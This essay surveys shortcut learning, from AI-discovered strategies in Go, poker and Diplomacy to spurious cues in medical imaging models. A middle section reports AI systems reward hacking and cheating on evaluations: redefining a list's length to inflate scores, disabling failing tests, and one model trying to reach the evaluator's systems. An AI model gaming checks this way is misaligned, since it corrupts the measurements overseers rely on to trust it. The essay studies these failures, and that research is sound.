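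If a proof passes a check, its steps are correct whether they came from a lucky guess, a superficial pattern in the training data or a deep idea. Mathematicians could therefore accept the machine-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 without first understanding how the systems had found them. But the check does not test the system itself, which may fail on the next theorem if it relies on shortcuts.

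KataGo has no such protection, because nothing checks its evaluation of a position before it moves. A check would require a proof that a group of stones is safe against every possible reply, which is usually infeasible on a full board.

Specification gaming is still possible, but only in the statement to be proved. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$. Someone who forgets this may write a theorem that differs from the one they intended. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, and the checker will rightly accept a worthless proof. People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so reading them is much easier than following every step.

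A correct proof may also fail to satisfy mathematicians. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated systems often produce results that give little idea of why something is true. A correct proof of this kind still establishes the theorem, though it is worth looking for one that explains it better.

### What people learned from the machines

People came to understand many of the machines' strategies. In 2023 Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professional players had made between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be of higher quality than earlier novelties. Because a Go program evaluated the moves, some of the improvement may only reflect that people had begun to play like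 programs. But programs are so much stronger than people that playing like them is probably an improvement in most positions.

Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, trained for 40 days without any human games. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

Libratus, a program that defeated top poker professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 on a $100 pot, while people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Noam Brown, who led the development of Libratus, told an interviewer that good players had avoided such large bets because they associated them with bad players, who make them for no reason. Anyone judging the strategy by its resemblance to expert play would therefore have rejected it. But these bets work very well in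 the right situations and with the right mix of hands. Poker players learned from Libratus, and the bets have become much more common in high-stakes games.

The board game Diplomacy is a more doubtful case, because success depends on what the other players believe. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, tended to play Germany as a naval power, which left its western border open to France. Most people playing France didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a German fleet. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with the developers, told Dharna and colleagues that he had adopted some of the program's tactics, such as giving up his home territory for areas that are easier to defend. He still doesn't play the full German opening, although he suspects it would improve his average result, because he hates the thought of throwing away a good game. The opening might also stop working once people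 playing France learned to expect it, even if the rules and scoring hadn't changed.

In 2023, Schut and colleagues tried to teach people chess concepts taken from AlphaZero. They searched its internal states for concepts that were rare in human games, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and solved a further set. All four did better on the later set. The experiment had too few players to show how much chess strength people could gain this way, but it suggests that some of AlphaZero's concepts are new to experts and that experts can learn them.

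A strategy can be valid even if people can't learn it, since a win they don't understand still counts. Learning it matters more when the reward is uncertain, because people who understand the strategy can judge it on its merits. It also helps a method like MONA, which relies on an overseer's approval, reject fewer good strategies. An overseer in 2016 would have rejected a shoulder hit on the fifth line in Go, but one who has since studied the games might well approve it.

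### When a program keeps the score

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches for better computer programs. Language models rewrite a program, an evaluation function scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Hassabis compares AlphaEvolve's new way of multiplying matrices to Move 37.

Bäuerle and colleagues watched 11 mathematicians use AlphaEvolve for three months, in more than 2,300 experiments. The work led to several published papers, but reward hacking was frequent. One user reported that the system had invented a new type of list "in which it updated the meaning of length". AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function, but a Python program can define a list that reports any length, regardless of how many items it contains. If the evaluation function uses the reported length to compute the score, the score can rise without any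 progress on the mathematics.

Another user said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The developers added an automatic critic that looks for known loopholes before an experiment starts. The critic caught many, but new ones kept appearing. Users typically ran a short experiment, looked at what went wrong and tightened the objective.

An exact objective can also be too hard to learn from. One mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. The score didn't show whether the system was getting closer, so the mathematician asked about partial credit but warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting them all. The developers suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge. The boat designers had faced the same choice when they gave points for green blocks. A mathematician has the advantage that they can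 check at the end whether every edge is cut, and then ignore the partial score.

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, defined cheating in tests of AI agents. A model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how the test works in practice, making the result invalid. They searched the center's records for examples. The rates below are the share of records in which a model succeeded by cheating, and they are minimum figures.

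| Test | What the model should do | What some models did | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Break into a practice system and find a secret string | Searched the internet for the string or a solution | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in old software | Looked up a newer version of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in old software | Disabled the check that was failing | 0.2% |
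| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Attack a server through a particular known flaw | Flooded the server until it crashed | 4.8% |

Some of these strategies would be good ones elsewhere. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug should use the fix. A model that does so in the test is cheating, because the test is meant to predict how well it will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet. An attacker who only wants a server to go down doesn't care which flaw brings it down. But disabling the failing check leaves the bug in place, so it would be useless to anyone who wanted working software.

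NIST says that a valid measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating slightly differently, as using a shortcut or workaround that is outside the scope of the task or against its stated rules. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

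When AISI asked the models about such actions afterwards, they described the actions as wrong less than half the time and often described them as allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may have reflected a genuine misunderstanding. A misunderstanding matters a great deal to someone deciding how far to trust a model or how to write its instructions. But NIST has good reason to leave misunderstandings out of the definition, because they do not make the test result any more valid.

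If the evaluator's intent determines whether a strategy is legitimate, the evaluator can try to state that intent in advance. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text-based games, such as a hidden file with the answer or a bug in the game's code. A program then recorded whether a model used them. Twelve models did so in 17.2% of runs on average. In further experiments with five of the models, the rate mostly rose as the games became harder, and forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them. Any recorded use of a planted loophole is a hack, at least by the designers' definition. But the method covers only loopholes that someone has thought of, which probably would not have included a list that reports a false length.

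## How to find out whether a model relies on a cue, and where the cue comes from

Roth and colleagues could recognize a hack because they had planted the loophole themselves. An archive of medical scans has no planted cues, so anyone who suspects a cue has to find out whether it changes the model's output and what produces it. Whether the cue is a shortcut matters only if the output depends on it. In that case, the cue's origin indicates when it will stop working. For example, a pale tube raises the score for pneumothorax, but only someone who knows that doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis can tell that the cue is useless for finding new cases.

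### Encoding and reliance

Researchers usually test whether a network encodes a cue with a probe, a simple model trained to predict the cue from the network's internal state. Even if the probe succeeds, the output may ignore the cue. Suppose that a network's last layer has two units, where $d$ is the extent of a disease and $a$ is the patient's age in decades:

$$h_1 = d + a, \qquad h_2 = a, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - h_2 = d.$$

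| Patient | $d$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Output if someone sets $h_2$ to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Aged 70 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

A probe can read the age from $h_2$ without error, yet both patients get the same output. As the last column shows, a developer who deleted the "age unit" to make the network ignore age would instead make its output depend on age for the first time.

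Real networks can also rely on a cue less while encoding it more. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using pictures in which stroke thickness matched the class 95% of the time. When they reversed this link in the test, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.88. A network trained on rebalanced data, in which the rare combinations of digit and thickness appeared more often, reached 0.97, so it relied on thickness much less. But a probe on the part of the network that handled the digits could read the thickness correctly 84% of the time in the rebalanced network, compared with 80% in the ordinary one.

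Some encoding of patient attributes such as sex is unavoidable. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that a network may encode only signs of disease and still reveal a patient's sex if the disease is more common in one sex or looks different between the sexes.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either, since the probe may be too simple. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), researchers removed the information about sex that a linear model could read from a network's summaries of chest X-rays. A linear probe then recovered sex with an AUC of only 0.683, but a small neural network reached 0.994.

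### From heat maps to new hospitals

Attribution maps, which color each part of an image by its estimated influence on the output, are the most familiar test of whether a model relies on a cue, and the weakest. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* that these maps show where a cue is but not what it is. If a map highlights part of an eyelid, for example, that part might matter for its color, texture or shape. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) add in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that people usually inspect the maps one image at a time and assume the cue will be visible to them.

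Achara and colleagues compare models across whole datasets instead. They divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their typical importance to three models: the suspected model, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. If the suspected model's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced model's ranking is, the suspected model may be using sex as a shortcut. They describe this evidence as correlational. Two models can use the same region for different reasons. For example, the lower part of a chest X-ray can show both breast tissue and fluid around the lungs.

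Altering or removing the cue is a stronger test, because a change in the output shows that the model responds to the alteration. But it is hard to change only the cue. A black rectangle over a chest drain hides the drain but also makes the image unlike any in the training data, so the output may change because of the rectangle. Even if the output stays the same, the model may have used the drain along with a second cue that carries the same information.

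Experimenters can test whether a model relies on a cue without editing images, by choosing which images go into its training set. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to detect tumors in slices of MRI scans from more than 900 women with breast cancer. In the training and validation sets, every tumor slice had one property and every tumor-free slice had a different one. The networks were then tested on randomly chosen patients. The table gives the accuracy of a convolutional network first, then that of a vision transformer.

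| Property linked to the label | Accuracy in validation | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None (150 training patients) | 71%, 75% | 77%, 79% |
| Type of surgery planned | 70%, 75% | 74%, 77% |
| Ethnicity | 85%, 81% | 72%, 71% |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99%, 99% | 52%, 55% |
| Image upside down or not | 100%, 100% | 52%, 52% |

People cannot tell by eye whether an image came from a 1.5-tesla or a 3-tesla scanner, but the networks relied on this difference almost completely. Ten repetitions with different patients confirmed the results for the magnet and the orientation. The design shows which cues a network will adopt when the link is perfect, but not whether a network trained on an ordinary mix of scans relies on the magnet. In Müller and Berens's digit experiment, methods for reducing shortcuts did not help substantially until the link between thickness and class was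 stronger than 85%.

Testing a model on data in which the link between a cue and the label is reversed can reveal reliance that a test with no link misses. Müller and Berens also trained networks to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on X-rays in which the diagnosis matched the patient's sex 95% of the time. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.79 both on the original test set and on one with no link between sex and effusion, so these two tests did not reveal that it relied on sex. When the link was reversed, the AUC fell to 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

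If the suspected cue comes from the equipment, the cleanest comparison records the same subject twice. A woman's tumor, age and ethnicity stay the same if she has a scan in a 1.5-tesla machine and another in a 3-tesla machine on the same day. For $n$ such patients, the average effect of the machine on the output $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f\big(x_i^{3\text{T}}\big) - f\big(x_i^{1.5\text{T}}\big)\Big].$$

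The individual differences matter as well as the average, because increases and decreases can cancel out. Unlike the earlier tests, this one also helps show where the cue comes from, since a consistent difference between two recordings of the same body must come from the recording. If the output does not change, the cue probably comes from the patient, but it could still reflect age or weight instead of the disease.

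Validation at new sites gives the best evidence that a decision rule works beyond its training data. A new hospital has different machines, patients and habits, including differences that nobody thought to test. Because so many things differ at once, the result doesn't identify the cue. Accuracy may fall because the patients are sicker, or hold up because the same shortcut, such as chest drains, is present at the new hospital. Such validation is still uncommon. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%).

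### Shortcut testing

Most of these tests are easiest to interpret when any reliance on the cue would be a fault. Age is a harder case, because many diseases become more common with age and a model may have good reason to use it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, therefore count the use of age as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving accuracy. The user decides how much improvement is considerable. Their test has four steps:

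1. They train a network to detect a condition, freeze it, and train a linear probe to predict age from its last internal layer. The smaller the probe's error, the more strongly the network encodes age.
2. They measure how the network's performance varies with age. One logistic curve describes the share of sick patients it detects at each age, and another describes the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. The unfairness score $s$ is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring their direction.
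3. They retrain the network with a second output that predicts age. In training, each output sends corrections back to the layers they share, and the experimenters multiply the corrections from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes it discard age. With 25 factors and five runs of each, they get 125 networks.
4. They check whether unfairness rises with the encoding of age across these networks. If it does, they conclude that the training produces a shortcut. If it doesn't, the encoding is probably incidental.

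A score of $s$ means that performance changes by a factor of about $e^{s\Delta}$ over $\Delta$ years. A score of 0.02 therefore means a difference of about 22% per decade, although for logistic curves the difference is strictly in the odds.

Brown and colleagues applied the test to a public collection of chest X-rays. The probe's age estimates for an ordinary effusion network were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. They then left out selected patients to widen or close the age gap between people with and without effusion. They also tested how a network that diagnoses skin conditions performed on acne. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks that encode age more strongly are less fair.

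| Task and data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between encoding and unfairness | Shortcut found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 ($p = 0.016$) | Yes, weak |
| Effusion, wider gap | 11.2 years | 0.67 ($p < 0.001$) | Yes, strong |
| Effusion, balanced ages | About 0 | −0.12 ($p = 0.22$) | No |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 ($p = 0.075$) | No |

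Two groups of networks encoded age equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe could not have distinguished them. But performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the data with the wider gap. In the data with the wider gap, suppressing age roughly halved the unfairness with little loss of accuracy.

The acne network encoded age strongly and missed far more cases in older patients, but its unfairness did not clearly depend on how strongly it encoded age. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as too few examples of how a condition looks in some groups, or less reliable labels. However, the correlation for acne is only slightly weaker than the one that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, which makes the acne result less certain. They also applied the test to race,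 and found that a model for enlarged hearts had larger performance gaps when it encoded race more strongly.

Shortcut testing evaluates a training method rather than a single trained network. It indicates whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its size. It also requires records of each patient's age, and someone must first suspect that age is involved.

### Exaggerating a cue until people can name it

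Finding a cue that nobody already suspects takes a different approach. Lang and colleagues start with a classifier that does well, with an AUC above roughly 0.8, so that there is something to explain. They then train an image generator to redraw the classifier's images while preserving its outputs, so the generator has to represent whatever the classifier uses. A program turns each of the generator's many internal settings up and down and keeps those that most often change the classifier's output by more than 0.15. Finally, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looks at pairs of images that differ in one setting, describes the difference and suggests where it comes from.

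They applied the method to eight tasks. Most of the examples below come from photographs of the outside of the eye.

| Change that raised the prediction | Prediction | Origin the panel suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Fainter blood vessels on the eye's surface | Low hemoglobin | The condition itself, a known sign |
| Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low hemoglobin | The sex and age of people who wear it |
| Thinner pale ring around the cornea | High blood sugar | Selection, because the screening program refers its sickest patients elsewhere |
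| Paler edge of the eyelid | High blood sugar | Possibly diseased oil glands, a new hypothesis |
| Change in exposure | Abnormal chest X-ray | Portable machines, which hospitals often use for sicker patients |

Low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner setting also raised the classifier's estimate that the person was female. The panel therefore suspected a confounder and advised dealing with it before anyone considered using the model. The model might give a woman a lower hemoglobin estimate when she wears makeup, even though makeup does not change her hemoglobin.

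The images are good evidence of reliance, since the model's output changed when the experimenters altered them. The explanations in the last column are only hypotheses, and Lang and colleagues stress that their method can't establish causes. In some cases the experts could see a change but could not describe or explain it. The generator also needs a lot of data and works best on standardized images.

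A panel that knows the task may also see what it expects to see. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, compare this danger to a Rorschach test, in which people project ideas onto inkblots. In their study of how American judges decide whom to jail before trial, a network given only a defendant's mug shot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in the decisions. Demographics and facial features known from psychology explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, so the network was also using other information in the mug shots.

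To find out which cue the network relied on, the researchers altered mug shots until the predicted chance of jail rose or fell as much as possible. They left the interpretation to paid participants, who saw pairs of altered faces, guessed which one had the higher predicted chance of jail, and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. When asked what the difference was, many of them independently named how well groomed the person looked. A separate group then rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. When the researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, participants named a second feature, a fuller or "heavy" face.

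Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. The jailing rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter. The corresponding gap for heavy faces was 7 points, and the gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points. In a laboratory experiment, volunteers who played the judge also responded to randomly assigned changes in these features. This suggests that the features influence decisions, though Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have proved it for real judges.

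The network predicts judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior, so grooming is a legitimate signal for a researcher who studies judges. A court that used the same network to decide whom to jail would copy what Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively consider a judicial error.

### Choosing which internal features to delete

People can also inspect a network's internal features and remove the ones that don't belong. *FIND* (2020), an early attempt, showed crowd workers word clouds for a text classifier's features and disabled each feature whose words, in the workers' judgment, did not fit the class it supported. On two datasets of abusive comments, this unexpectedly increased gender bias. The workers had left in some features that combined words for women with abusive words.

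*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) uses features that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal state as a sum of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can recognize. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They inspected each feature that affected the output and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. Some of these, for example, promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

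On a balanced test set, the edited classifier hardly depended on gender. It did as well as a version in which the researchers chose 55 features using balanced data, which the human judges did not have. The method, called SHIFT, can therefore separate two cues that always occur together in the training data. Neither ordinary training nor IRM could do this with those biographies alone. But SHIFT depends on people knowing what is relevant, so they could easily delete a real sign of disease that no doctor recognizes.

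Later work made the method faster and partly automatic. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, or with a probe trained to predict the unwanted cue. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (2026) use the probe version to score autoencoders, because a good autoencoder should keep gender and profession in separate features. The probe requires gender labels, so this version loses SHIFT's main advantage, which is that it works without them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) returned to choosing features by hand, and needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

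A feature may also depend on the autoencoder that produced it. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of autoencoders on image networks, changing only the random starting point, and matched their features by direction. Deleting a feature had nearly the same effect on the output as deleting its match for 12% to 70% of the matched features, depending on the setting. A person's judgment about one feature may therefore not apply to its match, so researchers have to measure the effect of deleting each one.

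### What removing a cue can cost

A cue that correlates with the outcome usually shares information with the signs of the disease, so removing it may remove some of those signs as well. Suppose a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another. If a model's internal state contains no information about group membership, the model must flag the same share of both groups, which can't be right for both. Parikh and colleagues use a known result that limits how well such a model can do. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the rates of disease in the two groups and $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the model's error rates, then

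$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|.$$

In this example, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, even if the disease is otherwise easy to recognize.

In experiments on five tables of data about people, removing as much group information as possible lowered the AUC by 0.07 to 0.19. On two chest X-ray tasks, it lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, but the removal was incomplete, and the predicted risks became too high for one sex relative to the other. A milder method removes only the group information that remains among people with the same outcome. It lowered the AUC by at most 0.03 on any dataset.

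He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a similar conflict with chest tubes and pneumothorax. They wanted hospitals to be able to share a network's summaries of X-rays for diagnosis without revealing which patients had a tube. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be a linear score's average for patients with and without pneumothorax, and suppose that the tube makes no further difference to the average within either group. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of pneumothorax among patients with and without a tube, the average scores of patients with and without a tube differ by

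$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

Standard methods of linear erasure force this difference to zero. Since pneumothorax is more common among patients with a tube, either $m_1 = m_0$, so the score no longer separates the diagnoses on average, or the tube remains readable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues confirmed that it remained readable after standard erasure. Their alternative removes differences only within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear model had lost.

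The loss in performance also depends on the method. In the effusion experiment of Müller and Berens, one technique for separating sex from disease inside the network lowered the AUC on the original test set from 0.79 to 0.74, and raised it only from 0.46 to 0.49 when the link between sex and effusion was reversed. Rebalancing the training data instead raised the AUC to 0.88 on the original test set and 0.84 on the reversed one. The link was mostly artificial in this experiment, so weakening it removed little useful information.

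Models may have several redundant shortcuts and switch to another when one is no longer available, according to work by DeGrave and colleagues on COVID-19 X-rays, cited by Müller and Berens. A developer who removes a cue therefore has to test the new model again rather than assume that it now relies on signs of the disease.

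## Medical image cues that doctors cannot see

When a model relies on a pattern that doctors cannot see, they can't tell from the image whether the pattern comes from the patient's body or from the hospital's routines. Researchers have had to investigate case by case. They traced some surprising predictions to scanners, markers and admission practices, and others to real anatomy. A few cases remain unresolved because the model seems to detect something that only accompanies the disease.

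### Pneumonia at two hospitals

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labeling there also counted cases the radiologist mentioned only as possible pneumonia.

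A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Oddly, its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled figure can exceed both because the AUC compares random pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. In about 73% of the pooled pairs, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. In about 25%, both came from the same hospital. A rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore scores about

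$$0.73 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \approx 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. The style of the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right helped the network do this. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because the network could identify it with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image, on average.

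The network could therefore have used the hospital as a cue. To test whether it did, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
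| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on 39 pneumonia images. The balanced network did about equally well in all three places, which shows that some of the signal came from the patients.

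Knowing which hospital a patient is in helps predict pneumonia, but it can't help a doctor at Mount Sinai distinguish between Mount Sinai patients. Training within a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

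### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negatives from another, so every difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. The detector lost half of its performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

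A detector trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others also did badly, even though its positive and negative training images came from the same region. Simpler models still did worse on images from the other source than on images from their own. DeGrave and colleagues considered whether the drop arose because the tasks differed, since published X-rays may show more obvious disease than those of patients with a positive laboratory test. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

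They then changed the suspected cues directly. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the two sources. An image generator trained to turn negative X-rays into positive ones altered the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19. The networks could have learned that sign, but easier cues were also available.

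DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts also work at a new hospital, so a test there won't reveal them. For example, the difference in patients' positions was present in both collections. They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They measured the half of the performance that was lost at the new hospital, but how much of the remaining half came from shared shortcuts is an estimate.

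The way people collect the images seems to matter more than the type of network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 image collections for particular technical cues. It reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis to some extent in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in the other three, which medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain cues that nobody tested for.

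### Hip fractures and the care a patient received

Hospitals treat patients differently depending on what they suspect, and those decisions leave traces in an X-ray. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, with a fracture in 3% of the images. Their image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given only records of the care process, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, reached 0.89. Adding the image to those records did not improve the result.

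The same images also revealed the scanner model almost perfectly. To test whether the fracture model depended on such cues, Badgeley and colleagues kept the fracture cases in the test set and changed the fracture-free X-rays used for comparison.

| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
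| Also matched on the care process | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than guessing. A cautious researcher who matched only on age and sex would have missed the problem.

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a hip fracture model built by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. Fewer variables were available for matching in that test, but the models also differed. The Adelaide model first located the hip joint and cropped the image to it, keeping the crop at high resolution. The New York model shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, and its fracture prediction used only ten numbers that summarized the output of a network trained on everyday photographs. A thin crack could easily disappear in that process. The matched test therefore shows that the New York model relied on shortcuts, while the Adelaide result shows that a network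 can find fractures without them.

### Beer, beans and knees

In 2024 Hill, Koback and Schilling trained standard networks on knee X-rays to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans, two targets that no X-ray should reveal. The more than 25,000 images all came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

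Hill and colleagues deny that the networks had found a sign in the knee itself of whether patients drink beer or eat beans, but they also reject chance as the explanation. The networks could detect the make of the X-ray machine, the clinic and even the year of the image, and eating habits can differ between patients at different clinics. Attempts to block these cues had little success. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill explains that a network prevented from using one cue learns another that it had not used before.

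The evidence against these predictions is partly the identified cues and partly the absurdity of the predictions. Absurdity is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction can sound absurd and still have a physical basis. Beer drinking varies with sex and body weight, which both affect the knee, so an X-ray could contain some indirect information about drinking apart from any clues about the clinic. Some predictions that surprised experts have also held up.

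### What the retina reveals

An eye doctor cannot tell whether a patient is a man or a woman from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks that could identify a patient's sex from these photographs. They used images from 284,335 patients in UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS.

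| Target | UK Biobank | EyePACS | Result without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Age (average error in years) | 3.26 | 3.42 | 7.06 and 8.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure (average error in mmHg) | 11.35 | Not available | 14.57 |
| Current smoking (AUC) | 0.71 | Not available | 0.50 |

The two sources differed in country, ethnic mix and cameras, so a single camera trace is unlikely to explain how the model predicted sex and age. But both had also supplied training images, so neither test was fully external. The maps of image regions that influenced the predictions were even weaker evidence, because Poplin and colleagues made them with separate, smaller networks.

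Later teams tried to find out what cues the networks used. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained a network on UK Biobank images, and it classified sex with 82.9% accuracy. They mention that colleagues had suggested traces of mascara as a cue. They also considered a patchwork that might form in women's retinas because each cell silences one of its two X chromosomes. They rejected this idea because the network classified as female 33 of 36 people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome and so lack the patchwork.

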